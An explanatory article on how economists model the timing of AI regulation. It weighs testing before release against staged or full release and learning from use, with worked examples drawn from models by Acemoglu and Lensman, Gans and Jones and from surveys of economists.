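# Should AI products be tested for risks before release, or assessed after they reach the market? What economists argue and the analogies they draw

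## The question and the economic ideas behind it

Economists who study new technologies disagree about when society should find out whether a product does harm. A government can require tests before anyone may buy the product, let the company supply a limited group first and decide about everyone else later, or allow the sale and deal with harm as it appears. Most countries take the first approach to new medicines and the last to most software. There is no settled approach to products built on artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2023 several economists have built formal models to work out which approach suits these products.

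Suppose a company wants to sell an AI tutor to schools. The company expects it to help pupils with reading and arithmetic, but some teachers fear that pupils who rely on it will never learn to write for themselves. Under pre-release assessment, the company has testers look for false or dangerous answers, and perhaps runs a study with volunteers, before any school can buy the tutor. Under a staged release, forty schools use it for a year, and researchers compare their pupils with pupils elsewhere before the education ministry decides whether to allow it in other schools. Under a post-market response, any school may buy the tutor at once. The ministry watches exam results and can then make the company fix the tutor, or tax it, restrict it or take it off the market.

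Testing first keeps a possibly good tutor from every child while the tests run, and a tester who tries it for an afternoon will not learn how three years of use affect a child's writing. The forty-school trial reveals more of these long-term effects, though it may miss an effect that arises only when nearly every pupil in the country has the tutor. Full release reveals the most, but some children suffer the harm in the meantime.

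### Why companies may release too early and regulators too late

Suppose a year of sales is worth $30 million to the company and the schools together, but the tutor writes homework essays so well that universities stop trusting school grades, which costs applicants who never used it $40 million. The company and its customers gain from an early release, while the country as a whole loses $10 million. This can happen even if everyone acts sensibly and in good faith. Economists call the $40 million cost an externality because it falls on people who took no part in the sale. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, MIT economists who built a model in favour of slow adoption, rely on the same point. According to a summary by the news site Quartz, they argue that firms bear only some of the costs of misuse and so adopt a technology faster than is good for society.

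A regulator's incentives can push the other way. An official who approves a harmful AI tutor will face angry parents with evidence of the harm, but one who holds back a good tutor will face almost no complaints, because the children who would have learned to read a year sooner don't know it. If a tutor's expected benefit is $50 million and its expected harm is $30 million, it should be approved. But an official who counts all of the harm and only half of the benefit will reject it, because $25 million is less than $30 million.

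### What a quiet year tells a regulator

Before the forty-school trial begins, the ministry has some belief about the tutor, its prior. Let it put the chance of serious harm at 20%. Suppose that if the tutor is harmful, there is a 50% chance that the harm will become visible within a year, and that a harmless tutor never raises a false alarm. The year passes and nothing happens. Bayes' rule then gives the ministry's revised belief, its posterior:

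*posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

Here *p* is the prior and *d* is the chance that a real harm would have come to light by now. With *p* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.5, the posterior is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 11%. A second year with no sign of harm lowers it to about 6% and a third to 3%. Each such year makes it less likely that the tutor is harmful, because a harmful tutor would probably have left some evidence, though this doesn't prove the tutor safe.

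How much the estimate changes depends on *d*. If the tutor spends the same year in the company's laboratory, where no child uses it for schoolwork, *d* might be 2%, and the estimate falls only from 20% to 19.7%. So a delay is useful for learning only if something during it would reveal harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delay is sensitive to how regulators learn. Waiting is worthwhile if they can learn from tests or simply from the passage of time (lab learning), but it mostly postpones the discovery if they learn only from real use (learning by doing). A summary of that study, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

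### The value of keeping an option open

Two papers from 1974 make the classic argument for waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A country that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it cannot undo the flooding. If better information is coming, leaving the valley alone has extra value because the country can still act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

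The tutor example shows how the argument works and where it stops working. The chance of harm is still 20%. A harmless tutor is worth $10 million a year to the country, and a harmful one costs it $30 million a year. Releasing the tutor without knowing which kind it is has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million a year. If the ministry knows and permits only a harmless tutor, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = $8 million a year. The table gives the expected total over two years, in millions of dollars, assuming that one year of tests or one year of use is enough to show whether the tutor is harmful.

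| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the tutor; tests reveal the truth | 4 | 8 |
| Nobody can withdraw the tutor; only use reveals the truth | 4 | 2 |
| The ministry can withdraw it; tests reveal the truth | 10 | 8 |
| The ministry can withdraw it; only use reveals the truth | 10 | 2 |

Waiting is better only in the top row. Releasing immediately has a positive expected value there, but waiting has a higher one. This is the Arrow–Fisher result. In the other rows, the country does better by releasing at once, either because it can undo a mistake or because it would learn nothing by waiting.

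The size of the possible harm matters too. If a harmful tutor cost $50 million a year instead of $30 million, releasing it for a year without knowing whether it was harmful would lose $2 million on average. Waiting would then be better wherever tests reveal the truth, even if the ministry could withdraw the tutor later. If only use revealed the truth and nobody could withdraw the tutor, it would be best never to release it. Real products tend to fall between the rows. A ministry can cancel a contract for an AI tutor in a day, but a school that has laid off half its teachers cannot rehire them that quickly.

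### When nobody can name the probability

All of these calculations start from a 20% figure that has no basis. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A home fire insurer faces risk because it can count past fires, but nobody has a comparable record for a generation of children taught by AI.

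Some economists answer that every decision implies a probability anyway, so it is better to write one down and revise it. Others prefer rules that don't use probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the table's figures, an irreversible release could lose $60 million over two years while never releasing loses nothing, so that rule forbids the release. Critics usually object that it would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a million. The result also depends on which bad outcomes are considered. In a country with a severe shortage of teachers, the worst outcome may well be going without the tutor.

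### Rules beforehand and penalties afterwards

Governments can discourage harm with a rule that applies beforehand, such as a speed limit, or a penalty that applies afterward, such as a court's order to pay for a crash. For the tutor, the rule might require a study of pupils' writing before sale, and the penalty might make the company pay if writing declines. The rule works only if the regulator knows roughly what to look for, while the penalty works only if a court can trace the harm to the tutor and the company can afford to pay. A company worth $100 million that might cause $500 million of harm can lose at most $100 million.

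This choice of legal tool is separate from the choice of when to test. A company may test thoroughly before release because it fears a lawsuit, even if no rule requires it. A government can also base a Pigouvian tax on either the harm it expects or the harm that has occurred.

### Who holds which position

Acemoglu and Lensman argue for slow adoption while the risks are still unclear. Gans argues for early release where harms come to light only through use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study uncertain harms to third parties and find that neither approval nor compulsory testing is sufficient by itself. Theirs is the main model supporting a limited trial followed by a decision. The positions partly overlap. According to Quartz, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a kind of regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk industries may use the technology before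 high-risk ones do. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that harms surface while the damage can still be limited.

### What economists have said collectively

The largest joint declaration so far leaves open whether AI products should be tested before release or assessed afterwards. On 13 July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios (2026). The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They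 want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

A guardrail could be a compulsory test before release, a tax, or a court's power to award damages, and the statement does not specify which. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, points out that the statement is not a policy platform. The list of signatories supports this, since it includes both Acemoglu and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who had earlier objected to the Acemoglu–Lensman conclusions, arguing that rival nations might develop less safe AI.

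The argument that followed was still about timing, but more about when to make policy than when to test. Korinek had warned in the announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, quoted by Axios, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and blamed earlier steering for destroying nuclear power. His objection resembles the option argument applied to governments, because an early rule may also be a mistake that is hard to undo.

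Polls address the question more directly. Around June 2024 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly surveys prominent economists, asked its American and European panels opposite versions of it. Clark Center's *Regulating AI* reports the results. The Americans judged whether potential harms from AI are "better assessed by market deployment" than by trying to slow research and implementation. Weighted by each economist's stated confidence, 24% agreed, 36% disagreed and 40% were uncertain. The Europeans judged whether slowing AI's use would be "a more effective means of assessing potential harms" than putting it on the market and assessing it afterwards. Of them, 29% agreed, 35% disagreed and 37% were uncertain.

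Taken literally, the answers show that the Americans leaned towards slowing down and the Europeans towards the market. The wording may explain much of this difference, because each panel rejected its statement more often than it accepted it, and an economist who disliked both alternatives could disagree with either version. William Nordhaus of Yale voted "disagree" and commented "Neither actually. Need oversight". Acemoglu, who also disagreed, wrote that it was not a matter of either/or. The samples are also small. Only 36 Americans gave a view, and 17 of them were uncertain. Answers were weighted by confidence, so Caroline Hoxby of Stanford, who was uncertain with a confidence of 10, counted for as much as ten colleagues with a confidence of 1.

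The comments are more informative than the percentages. David Autor of MIT thought that some dangerous products should not go on the market until someone has assessed them. Oliver Hart of Harvard saw no reason to expect the market to protect people. Steven Kaplan of Chicago replied, in effect, that experiments will happen whatever the rules are, so governments may as well allow them. Larry Samuelson of Yale said that nobody has experience of assessing or controlling the harm from a technology like this one, which is close to Knight's uncertainty. Eric Maskin of Harvard, also uncertain, compared AI with gene editing, where people can probably assess some of the risks before deployment. On the European panel, Jan Pieter Krahnen of Frankfurt and Lubos Pastor of Chicago both opposed slowing down because other countries would not follow. This objection leaves open whether delay would reveal harms.

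Neither question mentioned testing before release, and neither did the larger survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which asked 69 economists about six policies between October 2025 and February 2026. Retraining workers had the most support, at 71.8%. The policy that came closest to restraining AI was a tax on computing power, which 45.9% rejected, but an economist can reject that tax and still want AI products tested.

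Of the American adults surveyed in June 2026 for Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk. They answered on a scale from strong support to strong opposition, which does not measure how long they would be willing to wait for a useful product.

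## The case for slow adoption until the risks are understood

Daron Acemoglu made an economic case for precaution in *Harms of AI* (2021), an essay published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He warned that companies could use personal data to exploit their customers, employers could automate jobs without gaining much productivity, and social media could corrupt political debate. He conceded that nobody had conclusive evidence that these harms were large or imminent. But he thought some of them would be politically and socially harder to correct once AI was widely used, so he wanted regulators to slow it down in those areas without waiting for proof.

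In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, made a similar demand in an open letter. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to Business & Finance, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed, including Acemoglu, but no noticeable pause followed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking anyone to stop using products already on the market, which left open how quickly society should adopt existing models.

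In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman examine whether it ever makes sense to slow down a promising technology. When they first circulated the paper in July 2023, they wrote that the answer was unclear. They found that slowing it down can make sense under conditions specified in their model.

### How the model works

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy, such as schools, banks or hospitals, uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ (lambda) per year. From then on, every sector using the new technology does damage each year in proportion to the technology's power. For example, an AI system that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation. After a disaster, society would want every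 sector to return to the old technology, but each sector has a probability η (eta) of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to take chatbots away from pupils even once it is clear that they harm learning.

Economists work out what is best for society by imagining a planner who makes every decision. This planner does not know whether the technology is dangerous but, like the ministry with its AI tutor, grows less worried with each quiet year. If the planner initially puts the chance of disaster at μ (mu), then *t* quiet years multiply the odds, μ/(1 − μ), by e^(−λt), where λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which disaster would strike if the technology were dangerous. If λ is 0.1, a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average, and an estimate of 50% falls to 27% after ten quiet years and 12% after twenty.

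At that rate, a six-month pause would lower the estimate only from 50% to 48.8%. The argument in the pause letter therefore depends on the further assumption that researchers would learn much faster during the pause than the planner does in this example.

The planner should switch a sector to the new technology once this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Let *k* be the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, α (alpha) how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ (delta) the damage it would do there after a disaster. The planner discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ (rho), and the two technologies improve at rates gO and gN. The sector should switch if

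*α − k > μλη × [ k / (ρ − gO) + (δ − α) / (ρ − gN) ]*

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back. The terms in brackets are what a stuck sector loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly sum that grows at rate g into its total value today. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 3%, a yearly sum that starts at $1 is worth $50.

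Solving for δ gives the damage threshold L. The planner switches sectors whose damage would be below L to the new technology and keeps the rest on the old one.

*L = α + (ρ − gN) × [ (α − k) / (μλη) − k / (ρ − gO) ]*

The threshold rises as the planner becomes more confident and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. It is lower when a disaster is more likely or when more sectors would be unable to stop using the new technology.

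### A worked example

Suppose the new technology is twice as good as the old one, with α = 1, ρ = 0.05, gO = 0.02, gN = 0.03, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and the planner puts the chance of a disaster at 50%. Then L is about 1.07, so only sectors where the damage would be less than 1.07 times output should switch to the new technology.

For example, a sector might produce 1 unit a year with the old technology and 2 with the new one, but the new one would cause 2.1 units of damage a year after a disaster. Switching gains 1 unit this year. If the sector gets stuck with the new technology after a disaster, it loses the old output, worth 1/0.03, or about 33 units, and causes net harm of 0.1 units a year, worth 0.1/0.02 = 5 units. The yearly chance of this is 2.5%, so the expected loss is about 0.96 units, which is less than the gain, and the sector should switch. If the damage were 2.2 units a year,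 the expected loss would be about 1.08 units and the sector should wait.

After ten quiet years, the estimate is down to 27%. L is then about 1.41 if the new technology is still exactly twice as good, or about 1.51 if its lead has widened in line with the growth rates. The table continues the example with a widening lead and with potential damage spread evenly across sectors from one to five times output, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

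| Years without a disaster | Estimated chance of disaster | Sectors that should have switched, if gN is 3% | The same, if gN is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| 20 | 12% | 43% | 25% |
| 30 | 5% | 100% | 74% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates because the estimate, μ, is in the denominator. Each time μ halves, the excess damage the planner can accept at least doubles.

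Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their formula with an old and a new technology that start at equal quality. They assume a 20% chance of disaster, about double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, every sector should stay on the old one for the first 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, every sector should wait only nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. The faster-improving technology becomes worth using sooner, but it should take longer to spread to the most dangerous sectors.

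### Why faster progress calls for more patience

Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly. In the worked example, raising gN from 3% to 4% lowers the starting threshold from about 1.07 to about 1.03. For the sector with damage of 2.1 units, this year's gain is still 1 unit, but the net harm after a disaster now grows faster, which raises its total value from 5 units to 10. The expected loss rises from 0.96 to 1.08, more than the gain, so the sector should wait. Waiting also gives up relatively less, because when benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a precautionary motive. Like Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, it comes from irreversibility and doesn't depend on risk aversion.

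The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's power. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman instead fix the amount of damage in each sector. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and the technology spreads much sooner at either growth rate. They think proportional damage fits AI better. This is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less so for the AI tutor, since pupils who never learn to write lose about as much however good the tutor is. The result also reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

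The model also works only if the growth rate, gN, is below the discount rate, ρ. As gN approaches ρ, the best level of adoption falls to zero. With a discount rate of 4%, the model cannot handle an AI boom that raises growth to 10% a year, even though people would most want advice in such a case.

### Why firms move too early and in the wrong order

A firm weighs the same gain against only the part of the damage it would bear itself. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set that part at the square root of the total, so a firm facing damage of four times output counts only two times output. In the worked example with gN at 3%, 32% of sectors would then be using the technology after ten years, compared with an ideal of 13%. By year 20 every sector would be using it, compared with an ideal of 43%.

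Industries can also adopt AI in the wrong order. Suppose AI-written disinformation on social media would do damage equal to four times output, but the platforms would bear only an amount equal to output. An unreliable billing system in hospitals would do damage equal to 1.5 times output, all borne by the hospitals. The platforms would adopt first because they have less to lose, although society would prefer them to adopt last.

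A separate tax for each sector can correct both mistakes. Each year it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. At the start of the worked example, the platforms would owe 3.75 times their output, which amounts to a ban. After 30 quiet years, the tax would fall to about 36% of output. It fades away only if λ is greater than gN, that is, if society learns about the danger faster than the technology grows.

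Regulators may not know enough to set a separate tax for each sector. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption, but platforms would still adopt the technology before hospitals. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning its use in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm and letting the others choose freely. They prove that some ban of this kind is always better than doing nothing if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. The first firm to adopt in a high-damage sector does so too early, so making it wait slightly longer is a gain. A permanent ban is never best in the model, because the technology eventually becomes good enough, and the danger unlikely enough, to justify using it everywhere.

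Acemoglu and Lensman call this policy a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial with a limited number of users and theirs involves no supervision. The regulator needs only a rough ranking of sectors by potential harm and an end date for the ban. They consider such a ranking realistic because the European Union's AI Act already applies different rules to "high risk" uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

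The model therefore deals with the pace of adoption and does not include testing. A government that accepted it would have a reason to be cautious about wide release, but could follow it without examining any products. To use the model to justify compulsory testing, one must also show that tests reveal danger faster than waiting does.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The worst outcome for Acemoglu and Lensman is a permanent stream of damage that counts the same as lost output. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers a worse one, human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, supposes that advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries some risk every year of killing everyone. His rule is to keep using the AI until

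*value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction*

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly 6 times average annual consumption of around $40,000. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the threshold for stopping is 10 times consumption, so society should continue. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money stops adding to wellbeing. If doubling consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would increase 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way would be about one in three.

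Jones himself finds some consequences of log preferences unappealing, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start using the AI. Most of the economic literature also assumes that the value of extra money declines faster than in the log case. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common assumption, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The best policy at a 1% yearly risk is then to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, so how much the answer changes with the assumptions is more informative than any single result.

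In a second version of the model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, when AI is adopted. For a coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings 10% growth and only 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption at once. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives can compensate for a risk to life in a way that more consumption cannot. This weakens the case for caution about an AI system that would cure cancer and strengthens it for one that would mainly make people richer.

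Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* doesn't include learning, so it can show whether a gamble is worth taking but not when. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety work lowers the risk. Tom Houlden's extension of the model allows deployment to be paused for such work and the economy to grow without advanced AI. He finds that these additions weaken the case for accepting high risks.

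Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only people alive today, he finds that spending should be 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

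The high estimate of how much to spend on safety comes mainly from the value placed on life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The weak point is the assumption about how much safety the money would buy. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

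### Can society learn without using the technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster is just as likely in a given year if no sector uses the new technology as if every sector does. If no sector uses it, the disaster does no damage, and people learn that the technology is dangerous. This is largely why delay is attractive in the model. In the slower case of their illustration, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9% before any sector adopts the technology.

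They defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is reasonable for some of the harms they mention, such as cyberattacks, because a security researcher can show that an AI system helps with them before any company has bought it. Mass unemployment, another of their examples, would not show up that way. Their defence is also weaker than what the model requires, because recognising a harm without *widespread* adoption may still take some adoption. Gans's argument for early release starts from this gap.

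The 2023 working paper explains that the assumption was chosen partly because it makes the model easier to solve. It adds that early adoption might in practice speed up learning or increase the risk, and that sectors might learn separately how to use the technology safely. Either possibility could justify experiments in a few sectors, which the paper leaves for future work. The paper also notes that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

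*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post that welcomed the paper, also lists learning from selective early use as a reason to move faster. It adds two objections that the model does not cover, because the model assumes the planner controls everything. One is Cowen's point about rival nations. The other is that a central regulator could make the technology riskier, for example by driving development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

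The model helps identify where to experiment, although it leaves out what people would learn from an experiment. In the worked example, lowering the chance of getting stuck with the new technology from one in two to one in ten raises the starting threshold from 1.07 to 2.67 and the share of sectors that can adopt immediately from 2% to 42%. The best candidates for early use are therefore sectors that could easily go back to the old technology, including some where the damage would be more than twice the output.

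## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that society would learn much about AI's harms by waiting. He told the International Monetary Fund's magazine that nobody can discover AI's bad consequences without letting people use it (Henriquez, September 2023, *Joshua Gans argues that assessing the power and pitfalls of AI requires…*).

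He also thought the evidence favoured going ahead, because productivity gains were already measurable. In Tokyo, for example, software that predicts where passengers will be had helped inexperienced taxi drivers waste less time looking for fares. He considered the fears closer to "vague speculation". He concluded that "letting it rip" was right for the moment, provided that governments watched for harm, looked for its causes and experimented with remedies. But early evidence would look this favourable even if AI were harmful, because a company can measure a productivity gain within weeks, while many social harms take years to show.

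### How the model works

Gans sets out the argument formally in his 2025 paper in *Economic Policy*. His model has two periods, which can be thought of as years. In each year, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. If everyone uses it, society gains a benefit *b*. If the AI is harmful, society also suffers damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so the planner would never knowingly allow it. The planner initially puts the chance that it is harmful at μ (mu). A gain next year counts for only δ (delta) times as much as a gain this year.

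The important assumption is that the planner learns about harm only through use. If the AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first year equals the share of the economy using it, *x*. The planner always detects the harm under full adoption, half the time under half adoption, and never under a ban. A harmless AI never causes a false alarm. A first year with no sign of harm therefore lowers the planner's estimate that the AI is harmful, by Bayes' rule, as in the education ministry example. Unlike the ministry, the planner sets the chance of detection by choosing how many people use the product.

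Let *b* be 1, *d* be 3 and δ be 0.9. A harmless AI is then worth 1 unit a year and a harmful one loses 2. A planner that could never learn anything should allow the AI only if *b* is greater than μ*d*, meaning that μ, the chance of harm, is below 33%.

### If the planner can withdraw the AI

Suppose everyone uses the AI in the first year and the planner withdraws it if it turns out to be harmful. The expected value over both years is

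*b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b*

The first two terms are the expected result of the first year. The last term is the second year, when only a harmless AI is still in use. The total is positive as long as

*μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)*

In the example the limit is 1.9 divided by 3.9, or 49%. Between 33% and 49%, the planner should release an AI that it expects to do more harm than good in the first year, because it will learn from that year whether the AI is harmful. At 40%, the first year loses 0.2 units on average, but there is a 60% chance that the AI is harmless and yields a gain worth 0.9 in the second year. That adds 0.54 on average, for a total of 0.34.

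In this example, a partial release is never the best choice. If the chance of harm is initially put at 40% and less than a quarter of the economy uses the AI, a year without observed harm leaves the estimate above 33%, which is still too high for the planner to continue. The planner would have taken a loss and learned nothing that changed its decision. With a larger release, a year without observed harm would justify continuing. The information gained from each additional user is then worth more than the added expected damage, so the planner should release to everyone.

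### If the planner cannot withdraw it

Now suppose that nobody who starts using the AI can stop. Full release still reveals the truth, but too late for anyone to act on it. The best share of the economy to start with, when it lies between none and all, is

*x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))*

The one half comes from a trade-off. A larger release is more likely to reveal harm, but it leaves less of the economy to protect. The value of learning is therefore proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of the economy using the AI, and it is greatest when that share is one half. The second term raises the share if the planner expects the first year to go well and lowers it if not.

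In the example, the planner should release the AI to everyone if the chance of harm is below 21%. Above that, the best share of the economy to release it to falls as the risk rises, to about 59% at a 30% chance of harm and about 48% at 34%. When the chance of harm reaches about 37.5%, the best share drops from roughly 41% to zero. At 45% nobody should use the AI, although a planner who could withdraw it would release it to everyone.

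Some of these formulas are different in the draft that Gans presented at a conference in April 2024. The limit for reversible adoption has a minus sign in its denominator, which would raise the limit from 49% to 90%, and the formula for the best share has a different numerator. The draft also puts the point where irreversible adoption stops at 42%. At that point a quiet year would no longer justify full adoption, but the whole plan already becomes worse than doing nothing at 37.5%. The figures here follow from the draft's payoffs, which are correct.

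### If tests can reveal the harm

For comparison, Gans considers a planner who learns from laboratory tests. The tests have some probability of revealing a harmful AI during the first year, however many people use it, so releasing the AI gives the planner no extra information. If the planner can withdraw the AI later, it should allow release in the first year only if the chance of harm is below 33%, the same limit as without tests. If the planner cannot withdraw the AI, it has a reason to wait for the test results. With tests that detect a harmful AI half of the time, the limit for immediate release falls from 33% to about 26%. This is the precautionary result of Acemoglu and Lensman.

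The table shows how first-year adoption differs between a planner who can learn and one who cannot. An optimist is a planner who would release the AI based on current beliefs, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How the planner learns | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| From tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

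Learning from use justifies faster release only for planners who are neither very optimistic nor very pessimistic about harm. An optimist who can withdraw the AI would release it to everyone anyway, and a pessimist who puts the chance of harm above 49% would still refuse to release it.

Waiting for good tests can be better than releasing early, even if the planner can withdraw the AI. At a 40% chance of harm, immediate release is worth 0.34 units, while waiting a year is worth 0.54 if the tests are perfect but only 0.18 if they detect harm half of the time. Immediate release is therefore better only if the tests have less than about a 72% chance of detecting the harm.

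Gans expects tests to work well where a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as on the market, as medicines and building materials often do. He is less hopeful where people change their behaviour in response to the product. Laboratory tests might show that an AI tutor makes it easier to cheat in exams and discourages pupils, but not that pupils later find better ways to learn with it. The tests would then delay a product that does no harm overall. He still considers better tests a worthwhile goal, since they may be the cheapest way to learn.

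### Policies that make early release safer

A government that wants to learn from use can prepare to limit the damage. Gans suggests social security and education for people who lose their jobs, tools to counter misinformation, and stronger cybersecurity. He proposes a digital library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter. If someone in 2040 used AI to forge a photograph from 1990, the missing timestamp would reveal the forgery. He also discusses licensing private regulators that could respond faster than a government agency.

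In his Project Syndicate column of June 2024, Gans also calls for institutional and infrastructure reforms that make adoption easier to reverse. He doesn't say what they would be, but a school could keep some lessons and exams free of the AI tutor, so that its teachers and pupils could still manage without it. In the model, at a 30% chance of harm, the best plan is worth 0.73 units if the planner can withdraw the AI and 0.28 if it cannot. Being able to withdraw the AI is therefore worth 0.45 units, almost half of what a harmless AI is worth in a year.

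Withdrawal is also easier if a safer design is available. Gans worries that AI companies and scientists all pursue the few designs that do best on established benchmarks. By the time a harm appears, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace the dominant design. He compares this with nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. He proposes public funding for neglected designs, even if few people use them at first.

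Gans finds that reducing harm through these policies and releasing early to learn are substitutes, because discovering a harm is less urgent when it will do little damage. Suppose better preparation reduces the damage from 3 units to 2. Discovering that the AI is harmful then prevents a net loss of 1 unit in the second year instead of 2, so the discovery is worth half as much. The overall case for release still becomes stronger, and the limit for a product that the planner can withdraw rises from 49% to 66%. Gans writes that reducing harm lowers the rate of adoption, but that is true only of adoption for the sake of learning.

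### How soon the harm must come to light

In Gans's model, full adoption always reveals the harm within a year. The result changes a great deal if discovery takes longer. Suppose a harmless AI stays in use indefinitely, a harmful one does damage for some years before the planner finds out and withdraws it, and the other figures are unchanged.

| Years until the planner discovers the harm | Highest chance of harm at which release is worthwhile |
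|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 36% |
| Never | 33% |

If harm is discovered quickly, the case for release is much stronger over a long future than in the two-year model, because risking a year of damage can bring decades of benefit. If discovery takes 20 years, the planner should be almost as strict as one who never learns. Someone who thinks an AI tutor is as likely to be harmful as not should therefore release it if the harm would show within five years, but not if it would take ten.

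Jobs are a useful test because Gans counts the replacement of workers among the harms that only real use can reveal. *Learning by Doing* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson of employment since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Employment growth among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI had lagged 13% behind that of their peers in less exposed fields, while employment of experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap in young people's employment at 19%, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. These findings support Gans in one respect, because no laboratory test of a chatbot could have produced them. But economists took almost three years to find the first signs, even though governments and payroll companies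 collect unusually good data on employment.

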